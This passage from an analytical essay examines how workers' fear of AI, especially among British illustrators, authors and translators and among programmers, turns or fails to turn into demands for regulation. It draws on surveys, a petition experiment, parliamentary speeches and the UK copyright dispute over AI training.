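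In the survey, 20% of workers refused to give up their job even for a guaranteed income of 120% of their pay. The share was 23% among those who mainly valued the work itself and 14% among those who mainly valued pay. Some may have been expecting a pay rise, but refusal was about as common among low earners as high earners. Such attachment to a job could help explain why worried workers in Spain wanted to slow technology down but didn't want higher benefits.

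Jacobs asked whether AI would be good or bad for the country's political system over the next decade. People who thought AI was likely to replace their own job gave more positive answers, especially those who valued status. Many of them seem to have expected new opportunities. Among status-driven workers who expected AI to replace their job, 54% thought it would make more work available in their industry, compared with 23% of those who worked mainly for pay.

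People who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were much more pessimistic about its effect on politics, and the link was slightly stronger among workers who valued their jobs for more than the pay. Among those expecting severe harm, people who valued the work itself were 0.98 standard deviations more pessimistic than average, compared with 0.84 for people who worked for pay.

These results are correlations, and gloomy people may answer every question about AI gloomily. The question also measured pessimism about politics rather than demand for regulation, and fear for one's own job had no clear link to voting for populist parties. Even so, Jacobs gives a reason to start the argument from expected harm to a whole trade, which may move people more than the risk to their own job. Illustrators and translators have expected such harm since at least 2024, while most programmers were asked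 only about their current jobs.

### From opinion to parliament

Few people act on their demand for regulation. Battiston and colleagues offered respondents a choice of three petitions on Change.org. About 43% said they would sign one, but only around 3% did. Just over a third of those who signed, or about 1% of the whole sample, chose the pessimistic petition, which called for protecting workers. The optimistic and balanced statements made people about 3 percentage points less willing to sign any petition.

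Battiston and colleagues conclude that politicians have little to gain from making AI an issue. In their petition experiment, politicians' statements reduced polarisation because each one had most effect on people who had started with the opposite view. A study by Borwein and others found instead that beliefs about AI already follow party lines and that politicians could easily exploit the division (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). The petition experiment dates from late 2024, so Borwein's findings may better reflect current opinion.

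Politicians have so far talked much more about promoting AI than about restricting it. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, studied 1.5 million speeches from 33 national parliaments between 2023 and 2026. They used a language model to find speeches about AI and work and to label the responses speakers proposed.

| Proposed response to AI and work | Share of all proposals |
|---|---|
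| Help companies adopt AI and invest in it | 55.2% |
| Regulate or restrict AI | 21.8% |
| Train workers | 20.6% |
| Compensate people who lose out | 2.3% |

Even in 2026, fewer than one speech in a hundred was about AI and work. The radical left was the only group of parties that mainly proposed regulation, while greens split evenly between regulating and promoting AI. Workers exposed to automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties, but those parties sided with the mainstream right in promoting AI. Governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to favour adoption.

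Speeches are an imperfect guide to laws, since a ministry can write detailed rules that parliament barely debates. Still, they suggest that fear alone isn't enough to produce regulation, because most parties have other priorities.

### What the professions ask for

British creators have made some of the most detailed demands. In January 2026 the Society of Authors, the Association of Illustrators, the actors' union Equity, the Independent Society of Musicians and the Association of Photographers published *Brave New World?*, a report that drew on evidence from more than 10,000 creators. Creative Boom describes their campaign as a call for fairness rather than a rejection of technology.

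The report proposes a framework called CLEAR. According to Publishers Weekly, it would require AI companies to get creators' consent, license the work they use, train their models ethically, account for how they have used copyrighted work, and pay for it. These demands follow from the grievance over training data, which is much more common among creators than loss of work.

The report's figures for translators' and illustrators' losses match the Society of Authors' survey from January 2024, so they were already two years old when the report came out. The report also says that 86% of authors have lost earnings to AI, compared with 39% of novelists in Collett's 2025 survey. The 86% may cover different kinds of writers, or people who had lost income may have been more likely to respond.

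The CLEAR framework might not reduce creators' fear for their income by much, since image generators trained on licensed pictures could still take commissions from them. Licensing payments would help illustrators whose pictures AI companies want, but would do little for beginners with few pictures to license.

Other proposals deal more directly with lost work. Katell and colleagues recommend minimum quotas for human creative input in work made with AI, a ban on "buy-out" clauses, and a council for each part of the creative industries, which could address pay and conditions. These councils could help a commercial translator whose agency has halved her rate, while a copyright licence probably wouldn't.

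Programmers don't seem to have made a comparable set of joint demands. The nearest equivalent is *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter from July 2026 in which more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. It concerns the speed of AI progress rather than programmers' pay or rights. Its signatories also aren't typical programmers, most of whom work for companies that use AI rather than build it.

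Worry about society as a whole explains the letter better than fear for one's own job. Slower AI progress could still help programmers by giving them more time to adapt to coding agents.

### The British dispute over copyright and training

The campaign by British creators shows how hard it can be to turn organised demand into law. In December 2024 the government began consulting on copyright and AI. Its preferred option was to let AI companies train on published work unless the owner opted out. An illustrator would have had to find out how to opt out, then do so for each picture or each company. Creators wanted companies to have to ask first.

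The dispute then turned to the Data (Use and Access) Bill. The broadcasting union Bectu and the Trades Union Congress wanted an opt-in system and a requirement for AI companies to disclose their training data, Katell and colleagues report, while Equity wanted new rights over a performer's likeness. Some of the unions' proposals won broad support in the House of Lords, where the filmmaker Beeban Kidron led the campaign. But Parliament passed the bill in June 2025 without an opt-in system or a duty to disclose, and left the government to report on the subject later.

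According to *Brave New World?*, 95% of responses to the consultation supported licensing. Anyone could respond, and creators' organisations had urged their members to take part. The figure therefore reflects how well the creative trades had organised rather than public opinion.

The government made no commitment when the report came out. According to The Independent's *Nearly three-quarters of musicians fear AI will threaten their careers*, a spokesperson said it was "continuing to engage with creatives" to find a solution that would let them thrive. The prime minister also wanted Britain to be a world leader in AI. By early 2026, two years after the Society of Authors' survey found widespread fear, creators had persuaded many members of the House of Lords but had not won the law they wanted.

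So far, this outcome counts against the prediction that regulation will serve the most fearful trades. Creators may still have influenced the government, since it did not write its preferred opt-out into the 2025 law.

### Whether organisation and legal rights matter more than fear

A rival explanation is that professions shape regulation when they have an organisation to represent them and a legal right to defend, however afraid their members are. A first check is to compare the sizes of the professions. The United States has more than 1.5 million software developers, around 140,000 writers and authors, and fewer than 80,000 interpreters and translators. If 15% of those developers, the share in Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, saw AI as a threat to their job, that would be about 225,000 people, roughly as many as all the country's writers and translators combined.

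The number of worried people in each profession therefore can't explain why authors and illustrators have been more prominent than programmers in the argument over regulation. The intensity of their fear might, because a novelist who expects to lose her career has more reason to campaign than a slightly uneasy programmer. But legal rights better explain what they demand. Novelists and illustrators usually own the copyright in their work, so they have something to license. A salaried programmer's code normally belongs to the employer, so a licensing scheme would pay the company.

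Commercial translators are a better test of whether fear shapes the demands, because they have lost a lot of work and seem at least as afraid as literary translators. If it did, a campaign for translators would concentrate on post-editing rates. The CLEAR framework instead concentrates on copyright, which helps literary translators more, since commercial translators often sign their rights over to the client. The alliance behind it also includes musicians, photographers and actors. They do very different work from authors, but AI companies can copy their recordings, pictures and performances.

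American screenwriters have won protections from AI through their rights as employees rather than through copyright. The studio usually owns their scripts because they write as employees, but they can bargain together and strike. The Writers Guild of America went on strike for five months in 2023. Katell and colleagues report that the union won rules on the use of AI in writing, payment for the reuse of material and a right to refuse the use of members' work for training, along with higher minimum pay. Most British authors and illustrators are self-employed and have no single employer to strike against, so they have had to ask Parliament instead.

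The effects of fear and organisation on demands for regulation are hard to separate, partly because bodies such as the Association of Illustrators both measure the fear and make the demands. Trades with active associations therefore produce more evidence of fear, which journalists and politicians quote. Programmers' fear appears mostly in surveys by commercial websites, which have no reason to turn the results into demands.

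Fear probably still matters, because it gives people a reason to join and fund these organisations. What people fear also seems to matter, since workers who expect harm to their whole industry are the most pessimistic about AI's effect on politics. Programmers are mostly employees, so they could bargain as the screenwriters did, but few belong to unions, and high pay has given them little reason to join one. If experienced developers start losing jobs as the youngest already have, they may have more reason to organise. Programmers, the most exposed of the four trades, would then also be by far the largest group of potential members.
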